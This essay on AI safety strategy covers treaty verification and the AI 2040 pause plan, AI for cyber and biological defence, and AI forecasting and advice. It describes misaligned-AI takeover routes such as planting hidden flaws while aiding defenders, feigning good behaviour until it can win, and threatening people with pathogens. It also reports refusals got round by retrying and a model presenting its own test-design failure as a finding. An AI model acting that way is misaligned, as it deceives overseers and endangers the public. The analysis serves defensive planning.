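Governments could have little time to agree on AI rules and prepare to verify them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If Britain used its 2027 G20 presidency to seek shared principles for AI, and governments agreed on them at the end of that year, they would have about a year to turn the principles into verifiable rules. They could set up whistleblower programmes in that time, but data-centre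 checks would probably be late unless the engineering had started well before the agreement was signed.

### A staged plan and its critics

The most detailed proposal for slowing down is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. In its scenario, Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries would declare their computing infrastructure, pause new training runs, negotiate for a long time and then resume training. Data centres could still run existing models during the pause.

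Kokotajlo's four principles in the interview are that governments should buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely so that others can catch up with the leaders, and keep the process reversible. Reversibility matters because the world would keep building chips during the deal. If the deal collapsed after several years, developers could have ten or even a hundred times more computing power than when they stopped, and the intelligence explosion would be faster than the one they had avoided. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, countries would therefore destroy the data centres built after it began.

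AI development would pause again in the mid-2030s, when AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and huge numbers of them would work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade by themselves, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs researching it at 100 times human thinking speed could solve it in a few years. If they failed, the pause could continue.

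He says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

The missing 1% could still matter over a decade. Carlsmith calculates that a project with 1% of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in four and a half years, and under Plan A it would have access to everyone's published research. Kokotajlo replies that a hidden project couldn't keep up with the public ones, which also continue to advance. His reply is convincing while the public projects are advancing, but less so during a long pause.

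In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that being able to see what data centres do doesn't make a treaty politically possible. Private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, and Congress, the courts and government agencies limit what a president can impose. Friedman adds that in China, AI could concentrate even more power in the Party-state. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that politicians will connect AI safety with China, and thinks the US government might take over the AI companies.

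Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. He thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. If these estimates are right, the plan would cut the risk by at least 35 percentage points, and work that made the plan one percentage point more likely would reduce the overall risk by about a third of a point. Very few alignment projects could expect to do that much, but neither could most policy projects, since a one-point change in how likely two superpowers are to act this way is enormous.

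Steps smaller than a treaty may be easier. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For example, a law could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely follows American progress. If he's right, some of the benefit could come before a treaty.

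### Collusion

Coordination tools could also help a small group collude against everyone else. Secret agreements to keep prices high often fail because each company can gain by cheating without the others noticing. AI that verifies compliance would remove this weakness. Two companies with most of the world's AI chips could use it to enforce a secret promise not to sell to newcomers, and describe the arrangement as a safety measure.

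Governments could abuse an agreement as well. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow every company except one it favours. Carlsmith worries that international restraint will push countries to merge their AI projects, or to let one country enforce the rules through military dominance. Either outcome could leave a small group in control of superintelligence. Forethought adds that tools for binding commitments could start a race to extort others, or lock humanity into a bad choice before it knew the choice was bad.

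Rules that expire unless countries renew them would limit some of this damage, as would spreading oversight over several independent bodies. Plan A's requirement that research be public helps too, since outsiders can object to a project only if they know what it is doing. A faster intelligence explosion weakens all of these safeguards. If outsiders need a year to organise a response, they will be too late to stop a group that gains a decisive advantage in three months.

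### Reasons for pre-emptive war

An intelligence explosion could also make war attractive to a country that is falling behind. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which gives rivals a reason to threaten or attack it first.

Suppose a country now has a 50% chance of winning a war, and its losses from fighting would equal 15% of everything at stake. Attacking today is worth 35% to it. If its chance of winning will fall to 45% next year, and a peace settlement roughly reflects military strength, it can expect 45% by waiting and has no reason to attack. But if an intelligence explosion will cut its chance to 10% within months, waiting looks much worse than fighting. Its rival could promise it 40% to keep the peace, and both would be better off, but nobody could make the rival keep that promise once it was far ahead.

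A slower explosion reduces this danger because power shifts in smaller steps, and countries can renegotiate after each one. Verification helps when a country would otherwise attack because it wrongly believes its rival is about to pull ahead. If the rival really is about to pull ahead, accurate verification could prompt the country to attack sooner. Verification therefore needs to be paired with limits on how fast anyone can advance, or with a way of sharing power that the leader can't easily cancel.

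Some governments might prefer to rely on mutual threats, with each ready to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues propose this approach, but Carlsmith finds it dangerously unstable, partly because it fails once a country can defend itself against sabotage. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share information about AI incidents, state in advance how they would respond to a rival's rapid scale-up of automated research, and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Diplomats could do all of this with today's technology. During a fast explosion, they might have only weeks to learn what a rival would treat as a reason to attack.

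## Using AI to defend against attacks

An agreement restrains only the governments and companies that join it. Criminals, terrorists and other governments could still use AI to attack, and an AI system that had escaped its developer's control could also attack. AI can help people build defences against all of them, but how much it helps depends on how many of the steps in building a defence need people, factories or deliveries.

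### Software and biology

Repairing software means finding a flaw, writing a fix, publishing it and getting users to install it. AI can already do much of the finding and fixing, so Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at AI speed in largely digital domains. They contrast this with biology, citing a 2025 RAND Corporation study. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to recipients one at a time.

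An AI that instantly designed a COVID-19 vaccine would have saved only two days of the roughly 22 months it took to give half the world's people a first dose. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, about eleven months later, and it took roughly another eleven months to reach half the world's people. Better planning of trials and factories could save more time, but trial volunteers would still need time to develop immunity or fall ill.

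Defenders in biology also know less than defenders of software about the attacks they will face. The flaws in a web browser exist before anyone attacks it, so a defender with the same AI as the attacker can search the same code and find many of the same flaws. But nobody can make a vaccine for a pathogen that an attacker hasn't designed yet. Until an attack happens, defenders have to rely on measures that work against many pathogens, such as masks, air disinfection and spare vaccine factories.

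Even in software, AI may not help both sides equally. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that David Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. For example, an attacker may be happy if an AI agent crashes a hospital's computers. If a defender's agent crashed them, it would cause the harm it was there to prevent, so the hospital has good reason to have people approve the agent's changes, which takes time.

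### The defender's window

The defender's window is the time from when a limited group first has a capability until it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders with access can look for weaknesses that most attackers can't yet find.

The window usually closes when someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't withdraw such a model, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one of these models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but that retrying a few times got around the refusals.

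Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, had cyber abilities similar to a closed model from February.

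One benchmark suggests that the gap has almost disappeared, though a single test is weaker evidence than Epoch AI's broader index. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities. But it trailed both at developing working attacks, and Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months for the same model.

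Defenders may have more time than these figures suggest if they get access to a closed model before its public release, but they will have less if someone steals the model or sells illegal access to it. AISI also cautions that we can't infer from the past gap whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The window for biology may be about as long. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks. The model refused none of the tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses.

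### What defenders can finish in time

Let *L* be the length of the window, *F* the time for work that AI can speed up, and *P* the time for work that runs at a human or physical pace. Defenders finish before the window closes if

*F* + *P* < *L*.

Now suppose AI progress becomes *s* times faster for everyone, including developers of open-weight models. The window shrinks to *L*/*s*. If AI also speeds up *F* by the same factor, the condition becomes *F*/*s* + *P* < *L*/*s*, or

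*F* + *sP* < *L*.

Each month of physical work therefore uses up as much of the window as *s* months did before. In the table, *L* is 6.5 months, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and progress is either at today's pace or three times as fast.

| Defence | *F* (months) | *P* (months) | Margin at today's pace | Margin at triple pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates promptly | 1 | 0.5 | 5 months to spare | 1.3 months to spare |
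| Software that users update slowly | 1 | 3 | 2.5 months to spare | 1.2 months late |
| A national stockpile of masks | 0 | 18 | 11.5 months late | 15.8 months late |
| A new vaccine for half the world | 0 | 22 | 15.5 months late | 19.8 months late |

The vaccine figure comes from COVID-19, and it is generous to the defenders because it assumes they can start before they know the pathogen. The three months for slow updates is a guess based on Mozilla's practice with its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, largely to protect people who are slow to update. The other times are illustrative.

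If the intelligence explosion happens three times as fast, the time available to protect slowly updated software goes from ample to insufficient, even though AI also finds and fixes the flaws three times as fast. The time available for masks and vaccines was already far too short. A faster explosion worsens that shortfall, which would remain even if the explosion were slower.

The result changes if only the leading companies speed up. Suppose they triple their pace while developers of open-weight models continue as before. In six months, the leaders make as much progress as they would have made in 18 months at the old pace. Open-weight models need 24.5 months from the start to reach the same point, so the window for the newest capabilities grows to 18.5 months. That would help defend against ordinary criminals, but it would give the leading companies, and any government that controlled them,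 an enormous advantage over everyone else.

A more immediate problem for software is that publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is, and AI has made this information much easier to use. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built one-click attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

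So users may be in danger as soon as a fix becomes public, even if the window for finding new flaws remains open. In the slow-update example, defenders finish 2.5 months early by the first measure, but users are exposed to attacks based on the fix for up to three months. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC now wants organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer of their systems to the internet.

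### What early access has achieved

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to powerful models so they can secure their software. The blog post *a year to fix security* describes Glasswing and a similar programme, Daybreak, as efforts to find and fix flaws before open-weight models can exploit them.

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows how much early access to AI models can help a well-prepared defender. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that after Mozilla gained access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla attributes the increase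 partly to more capable models and partly to better ways of directing them and filtering their output.

Mozilla used to think eliminating every exploitable flaw was unrealistic, so it aimed to make attacks too expensive for most people. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now have a chance to win "decisively". They would have to find nearly all the flaws that an attacker could find. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders fix 90, the attacker still has an 89% chance of finding at least one. Fixing 95 lowers the chance to 67%, and fixing 99 lowers it to 20%. We can't infer how many flaws are left from the number Mozilla has fixed, so we can't tell how close Firefox is to the point where the risk drops sharply.

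Firefox is also an unusually favourable case. It has an expert security team and can send updates to hundreds of millions of people. A small company that makes software for factory equipment may have neither.

Other software makers are also finding more flaws. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). By early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

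If attackers mostly get in through known weaknesses, finding more flaws will do little to protect the organisations they attack. Funding automatic updates, or staff to secure a hospital's network, may now prevent more harm than searching again for flaws in a browser that AI has already examined many times.

### A hardened network and weakened cryptography

In December 2026, AISI published a much less encouraging result for defenders. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Experts had spent five months building the network, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five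 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The test shows that following good security practice only when designing a network no longer guarantees much protection. It leaves open whether the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. A team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour might have stopped it.

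The low cost could also help defenders. A company could pay $50 to have the model attack a copy of its network, then fix the weaknesses the model found and repeat the test. It would be useful to know how many rounds of repair it takes before a fresh copy of the model can no longer get in. If it takes five, defenders are in a good position, but if each round reveals as many ways in as the last, they will have to rely on detecting intruders quickly.

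A few days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, a defence nearly everyone shares, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

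The companies' deadline is just under seven months after the announcement, with critical systems moving sooner. If other developers needed six to seven months to make the same discovery, the companies would finish about when the danger became widespread. If progress were three times faster for everyone, others might make the discovery by February. These dates are only illustrative, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses some time before December and are withholding the exact timing. They also haven't named the algorithms or published their methods, so outsiders can't tell how expensive a real attack would be. The government separately reported no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

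A quick move is possible only because the replacement already exists. The US standards agency NIST began looking for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. It did this because of quantum computers, but the work turned out to help against AI as well. AI might now design new algorithms much faster, but people would still want time to try to break them before relying on them to protect the world's banks.

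It is already too late to prevent some of the damage. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, which they could read later if they learn to break the encryption. Switching to better cryptography won't protect messages they have already collected. The NSA also warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Its owners would have to replace it, however quickly AI could write new software for it.

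### Human attackers and misaligned AI

The defender's window helps against human attackers because most of them have weaker AI than the best-equipped defenders. Human attackers also need materials and may fear arrest, retaliation or their own pathogen. Even partial success against them is valuable, since masks and clean air would save an enormous number of lives if they prevented 90% of the deaths in an engineered pandemic.

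If a misaligned AI is the most capable system in the world, defenders get no time to prepare before an attacker has a dangerous capability, because the first AI with that capability is the attacker. Copies of it may also be helping with the defence. A copy that repairs a power company's software could leave a hidden flaw to exploit later. The AI could also behave well until it was confident of winning. Society can't recover from an AI takeover as it can from a pandemic that kills a small share of the population.

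Ordinary defences would still make takeover harder. Secure data centres would make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself elsewhere, and secure networks would leave fewer places for it to run. Masks and spare vaccine capacity would weaken a threat to release a pathogen. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from several companies reached real-world systems, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Basic security measures would have stopped many of these intrusions. An AI trying to take over would be more careful, but it would look for easy openings first.

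Blocking one route helps less if the AI can choose another. Suppose a misaligned AI has a 40% chance of taking over by hacking, 30% by threatening people with a pathogen and 20% by persuading officials to give it power. If it can try only once, it will choose hacking. If better security halves hacking's chance of success to 20%, the AI will switch to the pathogen, so the overall risk falls only to 30%. If a stockpile then cuts the pathogen threat's chance of success to 10%, the risk falls to 20%. Without the better security, the stockpile would not have lowered the risk, because the AI would have chosen hacking.

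Critics can reasonably object that a superintelligence would find routes nobody had thought to defend. It might invent a new weapon or win over the people guarding the data centre. Zero Energy offers some small-scale support for this, since the models found a way through a network that experts had designed to keep them out. Physical barriers are more reliable in one respect, because a good mask filters out a virus however clever the virus's designer was. But a superintelligence that knew people had masks would probably attack in some other way.

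The objection seems right about AI far beyond human ability, but conventional defences are more useful against the AI systems that come before it. Suppose better defences meant that AI needed another year of progress, at today's pace, before it could take over. That would give people an extra year if the pace stayed the same, but only four months if it tripled. They could use this time to do safety research with AI that can't yet overpower them. Carlsmith calls the period when this is possible the sweet spot. If they used the time to build more powerful AI without understanding its aims any better, the delay would achieve very little.

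Using AI for defence is a weaker substitute for alignment in a fast intelligence explosion than in a slow one. It loses less of its value against human attackers, because a terrorist with a downloaded model remains dangerous even if every leading company has aligned its AI.

### Defences that need an early start

Chan and colleagues warn that physical safeguards can take years to put in place, and would come too late if people started only after dangerous capabilities had arrived. The physical work therefore has to start early, although much of the thinking behind a defence can wait for better AI.

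For cryptography, the urgent task is to replace equipment that can't run post-quantum algorithms and to stop buying more of it. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a deadline under the NSA's post-quantum requirements falls on 1 January 2027, and that the agency also wants systems whose operators can easily change algorithms. This flexibility is cheap to require when buying a new machine, but adding it ten years later may mean replacing the machine.

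People can leave much of the search for flaws in other software to future models, but they need reliable ways to install the fixes. A power station that can shut down its control system for repairs only once a year won't benefit from an AI that writes a patch in an hour. Its owner may first need to buy a backup system to run during repairs. AI companies also need to secure their data centres before they contain models worth stealing or capable of escaping. Chan and colleagues suggest testing some automated AI researchers on networks with no connection to the outside world, which requires suitable facilities.

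The strongest case for starting now is in biology. AI may soon be much better at designing vaccines, so another year of human work on a particular vaccine could lose much of its value. But masks, far-UVC lamps and vaccine factories will be useful whatever AI discovers, and they would help against natural pandemics even without an intelligence explosion. They cost money to maintain, and masks expire. However, if a government waits to order masks until a closed model can help design a pathogen, and the order takes 18 months, the masks will arrive almost a year after anyone can download a model with the same ability.

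## Using AI for forecasting and strategic advice

AI could help governments judge which dangers are likely, how soon they could arrive and which preparations would work. Governments can't afford to prepare for every conceivable danger, but some preparations have to start early. For example, a government that waits to order masks until AI can help design a pathogen will get them too late. Such judgements matter for all safety work because people rely on them to decide which projects to start.

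An AI adviser could make forecasts, such as when an open-weight model will be able to help with a biological attack. It could find considerations planners have missed, such as two backup plans depending on the same chip factory. It could also compare how plans would fare if the intelligence explosion lasted six months or six years.

When events move fast, officials and developers would also need advice that stays current. Forethought suggests a system that carries each new piece of information through an organisation's database and flags conclusions that may need rethinking. If a developer learned that its main test for hidden aims was unreliable, the system could list every decision that relied on the test.

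### What better advice is worth

A forecast is useful only if it could change what somebody does. In the earlier game between two countries deciding whether to rush towards superintelligence, a government should go slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 46% likely to go slowly too. If its estimate rises from 30% to 40%, it still rushes, so the better information gains it nothing. If its estimate rises to 80%, it goes slowly, and its country's expected value is 0.58 instead of the 0.47 it would get by rushing. But if the adviser is wrong and the true chance is still 30%, going slowly gives 0.34, compared with 0.40 for rushing.

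Other safety work would benefit in the same way. An alignment team could drop a method unlikely to work on larger models, and a funder could learn whether masks or vaccine factories would save more lives in the next two years.

Faster AI progress makes quick advice more valuable. A team of superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting political and economic events, may need three weeks to answer a hard question. If AI progress is ten times faster than today, AI will advance as much in those three weeks as it would in 30 weeks at today's pace.

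### How well AI forecasts

Researchers have measured AI forecasting more carefully than other kinds of strategic help from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices. The institute uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

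The best AI score on ForecastBench, where lower is better, improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended this trend and projected that AI would match superforecasters on data questions in June 2026 and on market questions in August. AI matched them about a month earlier than projected on both, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

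Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It points out that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, so people and today's AIs have answered entirely different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but agrees that the comparison gets less reliable over time. Developers also enter new systems every two weeks, and one of them could eventually beat the human score by luck. On market questions, entrants can see the current price, so a system could do well by copying it.

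The forecasting site Metaculus avoids most of these problems by having people and AI systems compete on new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points.

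The choice of bot still matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. An official who picked an AI adviser without checking its record could easily get one much worse than a good human forecaster.

These results have persuaded at least one sceptic, Robert de Neufville, who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, and he judged them close to human performance in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He now works with Preseen, which makes one of the leading systems.

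The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that chance plays such a large part in events like elections that trained people already forecast them about as well as possible. If they are right, AI will make expert forecasts of such events abundant but not much more accurate.

That would still be a big change, because expert forecasts are now slow and expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI system whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement doesn't prove them right, but few organisations would have paid a team to spend weeks on the question.

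### Questions about what to do

ForecastBench and Metaculus mostly test whether AI can predict what will happen. Leaders more often need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes ForecastBench for not taking its questions from real decision makers.

Conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a war if a treaty is signed, are closer to what leaders need than ordinary forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests about a year ago. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but couldn't say by how much.

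Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Countries may sign treaties mainly when they already trust each other, so peace would often follow a treaty even if treaties did nothing to prevent war. A government deciding whether to sign needs to know the effect of the treaty itself. An AI could try to isolate that effect by forecasting what would happen with and without the treaty in many different sets of circumstances, keeping everything else in each set the same, but nobody has shown how well this works.

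Researchers can't rerun history to check such an answer. The institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the effect. They can't do the same with a real treaty, so they will have to assume that an AI's skill in the game is some evidence of its skill outside it.

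Forecasts of an agreement on AI differ, which matters for work on such agreements. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, though that estimate covers a wider range of agreements.

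If no treaty is signed, that will hardly settle whose forecast was right, since even someone who gave it a 10% chance expected it to fail. Funders also need to know how much a project would raise the chance of a treaty, because raising it from 1% to 2% would do as much good as raising it from 10% to 11%. So the low forecasts aren't a sufficient reason to abandon the treaty. They would be if the AI systems could also show that further work would barely change the odds, but that is a causal question, and AI has its weakest record on those.

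### Forecasting AI itself

Decisions about safety work depend heavily on forecasts of AI progress, which people have been bad at making. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly.

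| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
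| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | 2026 |

Todd says his forecasts were wrong partly because he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread the early scores. Progress tends to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% on a test takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can precede a very large one.

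The five mistakes in the table are not independent, since anyone who expected the faster trend to end would have made several of them at once. The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, describing faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to about 75%. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

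AI forecasters seem to share the human weakness. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. One surprise could be bad luck, but it fits the pattern Todd found.

This makes AI advice least reliable on the question that matters most for timing. If forecasters expect an explosion in six years and it starts in three, a 44-month plan for verifying a treaty will fail, even though it seemed to have more than two years to spare. Until AI has a better record on such questions, planners should check its forecasts against simple extensions of recent trends. When the Forecasting Research Institute extended recent trends to predict progress in AI forecasting, it missed by only about a month.

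### Judging what matters

Good advisers also need to notice which facts are important, and AI seems weaker at this than at forecasting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The best two models averaged 65%.

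The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An official reading its report might have concluded that the tested models were much less capable, and less dangerous, than they were.

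Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

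The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use AI to check AI advice, since the checker may favour a fluent but shallow plan like one it would have written, and a busy minister might not notice that the plan is shallow.

Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one organisation, and they test research work more than advice to governments. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar, tentative conclusion from a separate test. It predicts that training AI on tasks with checkable answers will speed up narrow work, such as making software more efficient, without producing explosive progress.

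### Why judgement may lag behind mathematics

Developers have far less to train an AI on in strategy than in programming, because a computer can't check whether each piece of strategic advice is good. Someone who advises a government to form an alliance may wait ten years to learn whether it holds, and even if it does, the reason may not be that the advice was sound. Developers can ask people to rate the advice instead, but an AI trained on those ratings learns to give advice that sounds good to the raters.

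Philosophical questions can be even harder. People have argued for centuries about how to weigh the interests of future generations, and no experiment will settle the question. If AI speeds up technology much more than it improves such judgements, people will have to make very important decisions with little more wisdom than they have today. Alignment wouldn't prevent this, because an aligned AI could efficiently carry out a terrible plan.

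One reply is that developers can select for a large part of the missing skill. Many important questions have factual answers that nobody can test yet, such as whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on a much more capable one. Reasoning well about such questions is different from settling what is morally right. To train this kind of reasoning, researchers would build small cases in which they can check the answer but the AI can't. They might describe how they trained a small model, ask the AI how that model would behave in an unfamiliar situation, then run the model to find out. They would keep the training methods that produced the best predictions. Companies would have reason to develop the skill anyway because it is useful in many jobs.

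Progress in forecasting supports this reply, because forecasting also needs judgement and AI improved at it quickly once people could score its forecasts. The poor results on conditional questions count against the reply. If skill at ordinary forecasts didn't fully carry over to these questions, skill at predicting small models may not carry over to superintelligence, where a hidden difference could matter most.

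AI advice may also come too late. AI will plausibly reason well about untestable questions by the time it approaches strong superintelligence, but the safety tax probably peaks earlier, at mild to moderate superintelligence. An AI that could reason well about these questions only after that stage couldn't help people through it. The reply is a good reason to start building such tests now, but a weaker reason to expect companies to solve the problem in time on their own.

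### Getting leaders to use good advice

AI advice helps only if someone with authority acts on it. Suppose an AI gives the right answer 90% of the time, its answer reaches the responsible official in time 50% of the time, and the official follows the answers that arrive in time 20% of the time. Good advice then changes the decision only 9% of the time. A perfect AI would raise this to 10%, while doubling the share of officials who follow the advice would raise it to 18%.

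Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to expect resistance to AI advice. Governments already keep many policies that hardly any expert supports, so expert advice from AI may make little difference. People also repeat false claims in public that the chatbots on their phones could quickly correct. Alexander admits that the first time the AI systems seriously challenged his own view, with low forecasts for a treaty with China, he rejected the forecasts. He may have been right, since the question was so unusual, but a minister could use the same excuse to ignore any unwelcome forecast.

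AI has some advantages over human experts. People may find a forecast as precise as 11% more natural from a machine than from a person, and a well-known product can earn a reputation that anyone can look up. But governments face obstacles to using AI that individuals don't. A defence ministry may refuse to enter secret intelligence into a company's model, and an official who follows bad advice from an AI will still have to answer for it.

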